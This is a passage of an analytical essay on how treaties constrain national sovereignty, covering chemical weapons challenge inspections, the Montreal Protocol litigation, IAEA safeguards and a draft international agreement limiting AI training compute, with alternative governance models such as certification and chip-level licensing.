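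A right to leave makes states more willing to join a treaty, and Finke adds that a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. But members give up less when they know the others can leave. A country whose guarantor may withdraw at short notice will keep more weapons than it otherwise would. Rivals who could leave an AI treaty in four months would keep their chips and engineers ready, and each would notice the others doing so.

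Hathaway argues that states must be able to revoke a delegation, but that revocation need not be easy. The simplest way to make it harder is to require a notice period, and the right length depends on how quickly the parties can recover what they gave up. A country that has only paused its training runs and still has its chips can resume within weeks, so four months' notice may be enough. If the treaty made it dismantle its data centres, it would need at least as much notice as rebuilding them would take. A country that had scrapped its artillery in 1924 would have needed years of notice.

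## Inspectors and technical bodies under national law

Most states will never receive an international order to send troops, but many already admit foreign inspectors to their factories or follow technical limits that changed after ratification. States have accommodated much of this in national law, usually by adding exceptions that protect themselves but make the treaty less reliable for the other parties.

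### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans all chemical weapons, including their production and storage. It took effect in April 1997, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The ban is hard to check because civilian chemical plants can switch to making weapons. John Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) cites an estimate that a laboratory of 1,600 square feet could make a hundred tons of chemical weapons in a year.

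Routine inspections cover only the sites that a state has declared. For hidden sites the convention relies on the challenge inspection, in which one party asks the OPCW to inspect any place under another party's control. Article IX, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the procedure. The two states should talk first if they can, and a state has ten days to answer a request for clarification, but an accuser may go straight to a challenge:

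1. The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Executive Council and its Director-General at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop it. Three quarters of all its members must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
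4. The Director-General notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive.
5. The inspectors and the accused state settle the boundary of the site. The state must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may cover equipment or lock away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
6. The inspectors report what they found and how far the state cooperated.
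7. The Council considers whether the state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right. It can recommend action to the conference of all the parties, and it may make an abusive accuser bear some of the cost.

The Council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Eleven members can therefore keep an inspection going even if the other thirty object, and nine are enough if the accuser and the accused both have seats. A single ally could have protected a violator in the League Council, but here a violator would need 31 members to vote to stop the inspection within 12 hours.

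The OPCW has much less power to punish. Its conference can suspend some of a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the United Nations, but it cannot order anyone to impose sanctions. The accused state mainly suffers the entry of outsiders, one of the four losses a treaty can involve.

### The American objections

Many American critics objected to the searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause, or good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A treaty cannot remove this protection, since the Supreme Court held in 1957 that the constitution's limits also apply to agreements with foreign countries. Yet the OPCW would choose some plants at random, without any reason to suspect their owners. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated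 that some 10,000 American sites could qualify for inspection, according to Yoo.

This objection had a fairly good answer. American courts already let safety inspectors enter businesses with an administrative warrant, which requires the government to show a reasonable inspection plan but not suspicion of the particular owner. An annex to the convention also lets a state take its constitutional duties on searches into account when it grants access, but forbids it to use them to conceal a violation. Yoo found it unclear how taking these duties into account would work in practice.

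Yoo's own objection was that OPCW inspectors would exercise authority reserved for federal officers. Under the constitution's Appointments Clause, the president appoints the "Officers of the United States", in most cases with the Senate's consent. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must be such an officer. Yoo argued that the inspectors would exercise it because federal law would force owners to admit them and their findings could lead to prosecutions. No American official appoints these inspectors, gives them orders or can dismiss them, so American voters could hold nobody responsible for how they used their power.

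The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the view in 1996 that the Appointments Clause covers only people who hold a position within the federal government. Yoo replied that Congress could then have avoided the result in *Buckley* by giving the Federal Election Commission's powers to a private campaign group. Critics of the court's approach could also point out that state officials have helped to enforce federal law since the early republic without presidential appointment. Yoo answered that state officials use the powers of their own states and, unlike inspectors from The Hague, are responsible to voters there.

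These are good replies, but he overstated the inspectors' independence in two ways. He wrote that OPCW staff choose the sites, which is true of routine inspections, but in a challenge inspection another government chooses them. He also claimed that Congress could not use its funding power to restrain the OPCW. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that late payments, particularly by the United States, had left the organisation running out of money by October 2026, and that its Director-General warned of cuts to core activities.

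The Supreme Court has never ruled on Yoo's argument. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) gives the current test. An officer must exercise significant authority and hold a "continuing" position established by law, which usually means that the duties are ongoing rather than temporary or intermittent. An inspector who spends a few days at a plant in Ohio might not meet that test, although a defender of Yoo's argument could answer that the inspectorate itself is permanent.

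### What Congress did in 1998

Congress was still debating how to carry out the convention when Yoo wrote. Under the law it passed in October 1998, now in the U.S. Code, an owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the U.S. government must then seek a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, this is an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly if the government shows that the inspection meets the law's conditions. One condition is that most kinds of plant receive no more than one routine inspection a year.

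If the owner objects to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. It must give the judge the accusing state's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence that someone has broken the law. An accusing state that relies on a secret informant may therefore have to choose between exposing the informant and losing the inspection.

Congress added several smaller controls. An agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) accompanies nearly every inspection team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not attend. The president can object to an individual inspector, and no court may review the objection. Congress also let owners claim compensation from the United States if inspectors take their property. This provision addressed Yoo's complaint that a company would have no one to sue over a stolen trade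 secret.

Yoo had suggested separating inspection from prosecution, so that the government could not use what inspectors found against the owner in court. Congress did nearly the reverse for challenge inspections, requiring a criminal warrant and the presence of an FBI agent. But his main complaint mostly no longer applies, because a federal judge must now authorise any entry that an owner resists.

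The most important exception allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such exception. It obliges every party to permit challenge inspections, and under international law a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. A president who refused an inspection on these grounds would therefore comply with American law but violate the treaty.

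| Matter | Convention | American law | If every party had the same law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A party must permit a challenge inspection | The president may refuse on national security grounds | A violator could close the very site that others suspect |
| Unwilling owners | The state may take constitutional duties into account but may not use them to hide a violation | A judge must find probable cause | A judge who obeyed the government could block the inspection |
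| Samples | Inspectors may send samples to approved laboratories abroad | Samples may not leave the country for analysis | A country with no approved laboratory could prevent a full analysis |

The last two rules do little harm in the United States, which has approved laboratories and independent judges, but they would do a lot in a country that had neither. The first rule, which lets a government refuse inspectors, is harmful anywhere. In Iklé's terms, it lowers p, the chance that others catch a violator, at the sites where that chance matters. Suppose that inspectors who enter a secret weapons plant recognise it 60 per cent of the time. If the government turns them away three times in four, p falls from 0.6 to 0.15. The true loss is smaller because a refusal is suspicious, but a government that refuses can point out that American law allows the same thing. The same problem would arise under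 an AI treaty at any data centre on a military base.

### A power that nobody has used

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997, but the OPCW still has to be ready to conduct one. In 2003 the parties asked its staff to maintain a high standard of readiness, and the Director-General was still reporting on this in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

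States have had plenty of occasions to request a challenge inspection. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

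Later discoveries slightly support that argument. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Syria's new government opened the country to the OPCW. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports 26 declared sites and more than 100 others that may have been involved in the weapons programme. In May 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that Assad had hidden from them. A challenge inspection might have found some of these years earlier. But the state requesting an inspection has to name a site, and inspectors can hardly search a hundred sites during a war.

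Governments that make accusations still prefer other methods. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russia of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine and calls for the OPCW to identify those responsible. It asks Sudan, which also faces allegations of chemical weapons use, to investigate itself.

Requesting a challenge inspection is risky for the accusing state. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a site makes weapons, and that inspectors would find proof 60 per cent of the time if it did. The chance of finding proof is then 48 per cent (0.8 × 0.6), so the inspectors are slightly more likely to find none. If they find none, the accuser should still be about 62 per cent sure (0.32 ÷ 0.52), but the accused can present the report as evidence of its innocence. The accuser may also have revealed its sources, and it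 can expect a challenge in return.

The challenge inspection has therefore barely limited states' freedom so far, though they have had to prepare for one. Its value is harder to judge, because it could have gone unused whether or not it deters violations. Syria suggests that the deterrent is weak against a determined government, because Assad joined the convention, kept some of his chemical weapons and continued to use them. Presumably he expected, correctly, that no state would request a challenge inspection.

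### Limits that change after ratification

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, can tighten its limits through what it calls adjustments. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit normally binds every party six months after official notice. A party that cannot accept the new limit can leave on a year's notice, once the Protocol has bound that party for four years.

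The double majority protects minorities more than a two-thirds rule alone would. If 150 developing countries and 45 richer ones all voted, an adjustment would need 130 votes, including at least 76 from the first group and 23 from the second. The richer countries could therefore block a change with less than a quarter of the votes. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

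In 1990 Congress instructed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up its phase-out of a chemical whenever an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol required it. Congress thus delegated in advance, but within a field it had already chosen to regulate, and it could repeal the instruction. The parties also make less formal decisions under the Protocol, one of which led to a lawsuit.

### NRDC v. EPA

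Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers used on soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. The Protocol banned its production and consumption in developed countries from 2005, except for amounts the parties permitted for uses they agreed were critical. For 2005 they allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes, of which about 7,700 could be newly produced or imported and the rest had to come from stocks. They also agreed that a country should take its stocks into account before making more.

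The EPA wrote these totals into a rule in December 2004. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, claiming that the agency had ignored much of the American stockpile and so "permitted too much new production and consumption" (quoted in JURIST, *Federal appeals court upholds EPA pesticide rule despite treaty*, 2006).

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the case in March 2006 because it thought the group had not shown enough harm to its members to sue. After a rehearing it decided that the group could sue, but in August it rejected the claim. Judge Raymond Randolph's main opinion held that the parties' later decisions were not "law" that a federal court could enforce against the EPA (Randolph and Edwards 2006). ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) summarises the ruling as allowing other countries to enforce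 such side agreements through international negotiation, but not through American courts.

The Senate had approved the Protocol and Congress had passed laws to carry it out, but neither had voted on the 2004 decision. The court reasoned that if the decision were binding law, Congress would have let an international meeting make American law or let the executive change a treaty without the Senate, and that either might be unconstitutional. It therefore read the statute in a way that avoided the problem, and it found nothing in the Protocol that made such decisions enforceable in national courts. In a separate opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Edwards called the holding "precise and limited".

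The weakness of this reasoning is that the EPA needed the parties' decision as much as the NRDC did. Without it, the Protocol banned all production, and Congress had permitted critical uses only to the extent consistent with the Protocol. It seems odd that the decision could have enough legal force to lift the ban but not enough to limit the exemption. A court could have held that Congress, by referring to the treaty, had incorporated the decision much as it had incorporated adjustments.

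The constitutional concern was still real, and it resembles Bradley's concern about changes that the executive handles alone. American delegates had joined the consensus, so foreigners had not imposed anything on the United States, but those delegates worked for the executive. The ruling leaves adjustments in a stronger position than ordinary decisions, because the Protocol expressly makes adjustments binding and Congress provided for them.

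The other parties could no longer rely on American courts, and any government that wanted to exceed an agreed amount had less reason to fear a challenge from its own citizens. In this case the damage was small. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar challenge to the 2007 exemption, but the parties kept reducing what they allowed. By 2016 the American exemption had fallen to about 235 tonnes, less than 3 per cent of the 2005 figure. The court had left the matter to the annual negotiations, and through them the parties brought the exemption down, although this took more than a decade and the United States had to ask for permission each time.

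### Standing inspection by the IAEA

A challenge inspection happens only after an accusation, whereas IAEA inspectors visit routinely. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every party without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state reports how much material it has and where. Inspectors then compare these records with their own measurements and leave cameras and seals behind. These checks are meant to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

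About 180 states have accepted routine nuclear inspections. Many of them have little or no nuclear material, so the inspections barely affect them. The inspections are more intrusive for states with large nuclear industries, such as Japan and Germany, but these states know the routine in advance and their neighbours undergo it too. No government has to accuse another before inspectors can come, which avoids the risk that has kept challenge inspections unused.

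The IAEA also has a stronger power, which it has hardly ever used, to demand special inspections of places outside its routine inspections. In February 1993 it demanded access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the dispute led it to give notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq before the Gulf War, the agency's members preferred to expand routine access rather than rely on special inspections. The 1997 Model Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more kinds of places, often at 24 hours' notice.

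The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no duty to accept safeguards. In 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, West Germany and Japan complained that inspection would burden their civilian industries and not those of their competitors. President Lyndon Johnson then offered to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. All five nuclear powers later made voluntary agreements under which each state lists the plants it is willing to open and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. When the United States accepted the 1997 protocol, it again kept the right to exclude places for national security reasons.

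This exception does little harm to verification. The treaty allows the five to have nuclear weapons, so keeping an inspector out of an American weapons plant hides no violation. The American president's right to refuse an inspection under the chemical weapons ban is more damaging, because that ban applies equally to everyone. But the nuclear exception also makes other states less willing to accept more inspection themselves. Brazil has refused to sign the 1997 protocol, and its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament.

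## AI treaties: outside decisions on compute, training and deployment

IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and report what they find. The most detailed AI treaty draft would also let inspectors stop work before it begins. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, even a company in France would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector before starting a medium-sized training run. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the draft in November 2025. They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think nobody yet knows how to build it safely.

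### Limits on training, chips and research

Article IV of the draft allows training runs of up to 10²² FLOP without permission, requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bans anything larger. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, has a stricter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Many older models are public, so a treaty could hardly stop people from using them, but it could limit how much anyone improves them.

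These limits would have stopped ordinary commercial work in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 existing models exceed the ceiling they propose.

The draft measures hardware against the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. It covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and place them in monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips but would need approval to move them and supervision to destroy them, even if the chips were broken. Smaller clusters would be little use for cheating, since 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

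Research is harder to limit with a number. Article VIII restricts work that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations easier to hide, and an office within the treaty's technical body would classify such work as controlled or prohibited. Every party would have to punish prohibited research and stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it, so the international office would in effect decide what research counts as an offence within each country.

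Scher and colleagues compare this with American nuclear secrecy law, which can treat information as secret even when a private person discovers it. They acknowledge that the law's constitutionality is unresolved. A statute that criminalized whatever an international office later classified as dangerous would be even harder to defend. In the methyl bromide case, an American court refused to let treaty parties' later decisions bind a federal agency, which is a smaller step than letting them determine criminal liability.

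### Two governments and a technical body

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add members later. It would decide by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council would appoint for four years and could dismiss. This body could change the training limits, the cluster size that requires monitoring and the categories of restricted research, unless a Council member vetoed the change.

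The Director-General could also make such changes immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but they would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved them. A thousand modern chips could finish a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in about two weeks, so an emergency order could outlast the run that prompted it. Few legislatures would debate the order in time. Still, the power would place only a fairly modest limit on the two Council members, because either could let the change lapse.

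A veto usually keeps things as they are. Under this draft, that sometimes leaves a state free to act and sometimes bars it from acting.

| Question | Result if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Should a limit change permanently? | The old limit stays |
| May a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP begin? | The run cannot begin |
| Should inspectors visit a suspected secret site? | The visit does not happen |
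| Did a party break the agreement? | The Council makes no finding and imposes no penalty |
| May a party buy chip-making machines from another? | The sale cannot go ahead |
| Was a military strike unjustified? | The Council makes no finding against the attacker |

The draft does not remove the vote of a Council member accused of a violation. The 1923 treaty did not count the votes of states in a dispute, and the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both accuser and accused when its council considers stopping an inspection. Under the draft, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, the kind of veto Baruch wanted to prevent in 1946. Scher and colleagues think no AI agreement can work without both countries, so they give each the protection it would probably demand.

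Constitutional control is weakest over amendments. Under Article XIV, only the Council can amend the agreement, and an amendment takes effect for every party once the Council's members agree. The commentary says amendments need substantial support from the parties, but the article requires the consent of only two. An American president could therefore rewrite the treaty with the Chinese government after the Senate had approved it. The Senate could guard against this by requiring, as a condition of approval, that every amendment come back to it for a vote, much as Lodge tried to keep decisions on war with Congress in 1919.

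### A training run in Ohio

Suppose that an American company wants to train a new language model using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That would be enough for a model with about 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. The model has to be new, because the draft bans post-training on this scale. Sixteen H100s would need a year for the run, so the company would use a larger cluster in a monitored facility. The run would then go through four stages:

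1. The United States reports the run to the technical body before it starts. The report includes all the training code and data, which the body's staff may examine under supervision, and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which the technical body maintains.
3. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, must approve the run in writing. Either may refuse or ask for changes.
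4. The technical body can monitor the run, request copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

If the Chinese inspector refuses, the run cannot start. The draft sets no deadline for an answer and does not require the inspector to give a reason. The United States could complain to the Council under Article XI, but the Council cannot act without China's agreement.

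Cecil reassured the British in 1924 that their veto would let them decline any obligation they disliked. Such a veto protects its holder from new duties. China's power over the Ohio run would instead let China stop an American company from doing something on American soil that American law might allow.

In return, the United States would get the same power over runs in China, which is valuable. Any larger run might endanger everyone, in the authors' view, so a foreign government has a fair claim to a say in it. But the case for a foreign veto is much weaker for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, because the draft regards runs of this size as acceptable under supervision.

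Reciprocity would discourage arbitrary refusals, since each government would want approval for its own companies. It would work less well if one country had many more companies waiting to train models, because the other country could block more runs than it risked losing in return. Inspectors acting in good faith would also block some runs. If each inspector independently had doubts about one run in ten, 19 per cent of runs would not get both signatures.

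Yoo's Appointments Clause objection to chemical weapons inspectors would also be much stronger against this arrangement. A Chinese official who can stop an American company's work clearly has significant authority, unlike an inspector who only visits briefly and reports, and the position might well be permanent. Congress could require an American official to issue the final licence once both inspectors had agreed. That might satisfy a court, but the American official still could not approve anything China opposed.

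Small changes would remove much of the difficulty. The treaty could treat silence as approval after ten days, or allow an inspector to refuse only for a stated reason, such as a training method not on the approved list. The draft already lets the technical body presume approval for safe activities in areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. But a government that suspected something it could not prove would then have to let the training run go ahead.

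### The same run in France

France would have no seat on the Council at first. If a French company wanted to make the same run, an American and a Chinese inspector would have to come to France and approve it. The agreement doesn't require French approval, though French law could require it.

France would have very little control over the rules its company had to follow. It could send a representative to the research office, complain to the Council and propose amendments, which the Council could ignore. It could also attend a review conference every three years, and the Council might invite it to some discussions. Norway in 1924 would at least have had a plausible claim to vote on how many of its own soldiers went to war.

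The technical body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments to support their own verification. For France, this would include information about a company that competes with American and Chinese ones. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices, which would reduce the risk of theft, but they could still remember what they read. France would have no right to the same information about runs in Ohio or Shanghai. It might also have to accept auditors provided by the two Council members in some high-risk organisations.

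A Council seat would give France a veto over changes to the limits, but Article IV specifically requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors. France would need an amendment before a French inspector had any say over training runs, even those in France. Scher and colleagues leave the Council's membership to negotiation and expect powerful countries to join only if the agreement serves their interests. Each new member would also add a veto, making inspections and findings of violations less likely.

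French law might be an obstacle too. The preamble to the 1946 constitution, which still has constitutional force, accepts limits on French sovereignty that are necessary for peace, but only on condition of reciprocity. A treaty that let two foreign governments approve French training runs, without giving France any say over theirs, would at least be open to legal challenge.

### Inspections on a day's notice

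A party that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the country concerned would have to grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused would both have to accept the inspectors, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

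The proposal takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a large council vote to stop it, whereas an AI inspection could go ahead only if both Council members agreed. The United States could therefore keep inspectors out of a suspected site in Nevada by voting no, without needing the national security exception that Congress gave the president in 1998. France could delay an inspection by disputing the choice of inspectors but would have no vote on whether one took place.

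The two countries most able to break the agreement would thus be the hardest to inspect on suspicion. The authors expect them to watch each other with satellites, spies and informants instead. All parties would promise not to interfere with such monitoring when it follows international law, and to protect people who report violations. Such monitoring might be enough for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, but it is less reassuring for small ones.

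Routine monitoring would cover every large cluster, including those of armies and intelligence agencies, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. Sensitive sites could rely more on automatic equipment and admit fewer foreigners, but owners would have to turn off any chips whose activity the technical body could not verify. The IAEA has no comparable right in American nuclear weapons plants. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites might look unfair, though it is hard to imagine the Pentagon accepting the same rules as a university.

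### Who decides on force

If the Council found a violation, it could require a party to accept extra monitoring, restrict its AI activities or give up its chips. But it could only call for sanctions and recommend the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to bombing data centres.

No council could order a country to fight. Norway's main objection of 1924 would therefore not apply, and neither would Canada's.

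Article XII instead lets each party decide whether to attack. The party needs credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it should first try other approaches, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain its action, may not seize territory or overthrow a government, and must stop when the threat ends. The Council reviews the action only afterwards.

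The country under attack gives up the most sovereignty. Parties promise in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. Article II also makes an attack easier to justify, because it requires everyone to presume that development aims at superintelligence if it exceeds the Article IV limits without the technical body's authorisation.

Suppose the company in Ohio starts its run despite China's refusal. China could argue that the run breaks Article IV, that the presumption applies, and that China may therefore sabotage the data centre. The United States could reply that an attack on such a small run is disproportionate, and it would probably be right. But China would be the first to decide whether its own attack was justified, and the Council could not condemn China without China's vote. The same would be true of the United States if it attacked a data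 centre in China.

Two nuclear powers would probably not base a decision to retaliate on a clause like this. A smaller country would have more reason to worry, because it could not retaliate effectively or block a Council finding against it.

The article's legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that self-defence may require action before anyone has built the dangerous system. The Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject a right to strike at a threat that is not yet imminent. The Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. A party to the AI agreement might have consented to some action on its own territory, but it is unclear how far advance consent could make an attack lawful.

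The attacking country's constitution would still matter. Under the War Powers Resolution, the treaty alone could not authorise an American president to attack. But President Obama bombed Libya in 2011 without authorisation from Congress, and some future presidents would probably order a single air strike without asking for it.

The authors reply that states already do such things without a treaty. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that stating the threat openly should deter more violations and allows the treaty to limit the use of force. This is a reasonable argument for the limits, but a weaker one for the promise not to retaliate, because Iran never made such a promise.

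### Leaving without the chips

Article XV includes the usual supreme-interests clause, which lets a country withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that year, the country must place all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other parties may still take Protective Actions against it if they see credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

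A country that left the agreement would not recover the freedom it had before joining. France, for example, might join with thousands of advanced chips and would have to leave with almost none. The right of exit, which Hathaway treats as an important safeguard when states delegate power, would therefore do very little to answer the constitutional objection. Finke's proposal of four months' notice, by contrast, assumes that a departing state keeps the means to resume training.

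Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than those of earlier treaties. They argue that a country that could leave with its data centres intact could prepare a large training run while still a member and start it the day after its notice expired. The other members would then have to attack it or race it.

The terms would probably bind weak countries more than strong ones. An American government that believed its supreme interests were in danger would probably break the exit terms and accept the consequences rather than spend its last year in the treaty dismantling its data centres under Chinese supervision. The draft mentions but does not require a stronger method, in which each power installs switches that could permanently disable the other's chips.

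### The authors' replies

Scher and colleagues argue that they centralise only the tasks that need it, such as keeping the limits up to date. The United States and China would verify and enforce the rules in parallel, which is meant to reassure each while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy". This works fairly well for those two countries, but in every other country two foreign governments would do the verifying.

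They also concede that a government could misuse some of the treaty's tools, including concentrating chips, monitoring training and tracking researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and inspects nuclear plants. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards.

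That comparison depends on believing that someone may soon build superintelligence. A person who doubts this would see the treaty as guaranteed surveillance in exchange for protection against an unlikely event. The treaty's safeguards are also weak. It protects whistleblowers and confidential information, but it provides no court where a researcher could challenge his government if it uses the treaty as a pretext to silence him. The home state may oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but this gives the researcher little protection from misconduct by the home state itself.

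A better reply to the constitutional objection is that companies make these decisions now wherever the legislature has passed no law on training. *Taking control* (2023), a proposal for a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, quotes Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who object to "unelected tech leaders" deciding whether and how anyone builds such systems. In those countries, a treaty would take away a power that parliament has but does not use. That would still be a loss, because a parliament that has not legislated on training can still do so later, but under Scher and colleagues' draft it could no longer authorise a large training run.

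### Other places to put the decision

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international institution a monopoly on advanced AI. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The paper suggests a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs outside the institution. Each member state would make its own cloud companies enforce the ceiling and would help verify that the other members did the same. The Ohio run would fall below the ceiling, so it would not need a foreign inspector's approval, though the American government might add its own rules.

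Above the ceiling, a state would lose far more than under most treaties, because neither it nor its companies could ever develop the most capable systems independently. Hausenloy and colleagues' institution is closer to Baruch's plan for international control of dangerous atomic work than to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory they compare it with. CERN's exclusive position comes from cost and cooperation, since no law forbids a country to build a rival to its collider.

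Consortium members would share the benefits, but the institution would vet its research before sharing it even with them. Somebody would therefore have to decide which results are safe to release and when to build a stronger model. The proposal contains no voting rule for these decisions and sets political feasibility aside. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti wrote alone, similarly leaves the agency that would enforce the cap to later negotiations. A parliament could estimate the cap's cost to its industry but could not tell how much power it would be giving up.

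Certification would leave much more authority with national governments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or AI projects. An American regulator would decide under American law whether the training run in Ohio could go ahead. The organisation would judge only whether American oversight met an international standard.

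Under the plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, members could enforce the standard through trade. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A country might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

Governments already accept something similar in other fields. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime monitor jurisdictions, and in some cases check that governments enforce their own rules. The Financial Action Task Force, which covers financial crime, has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, partly because being put on one of its lists can make banking more expensive. Many have changed their laws to satisfy the task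 force, so they have given up some sovereignty without a binding order or any formal transfer of lawmaking power.

Certification has two weaknesses for AI. Withdrawing a country's certificate is too slow to stop a dangerous training run that finishes in two weeks. Certification also works best against countries that need access to the other countries' markets. If the United States refused the standard, every member would have to decide whether to give up goods made with American AI, and many would probably decide not to. The certifying body would then have far more power over France than over the United States.

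A third approach uses the chip itself to enforce outside decisions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes chips with a limited budget of FLOP. When a chip has used its budget, it slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new licence. A national regulator or a treaty body could issue the licences, even to chips with no internet connection. The paper also proposes chips that encrypt a trained model so that it cannot run outside approved machines until an oversight body supplies a key.

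Many governments have ignored orders from councils in The Hague or Geneva, but a government could not easily ignore a chip that stops working without a licence. If a treaty body held the licences, a member state could keep all its existing legal rights and still be unable to finish a training run. If each state held its own licences, the others would have little reason to trust it. One possible compromise is to require several parties to release a key together, but that would bring back the problem of the Chinese inspector in Ohio, and the chips would enforce a refusal automatically.

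The technology is not ready for this role. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that licensing through chip software could work within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. The secure hardware would take several years. A developer might also split a large run into many small ones that each stay within budget. For export controls, Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer the older method, in which an international council would agree on the lists of chips and national agencies would decide on each export licence.

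### The European Union's control over models

The European Union already gives an outside body power over AI in its member states, mainly over what companies may sell. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test a model and require its maker to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn in all 27 member states. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

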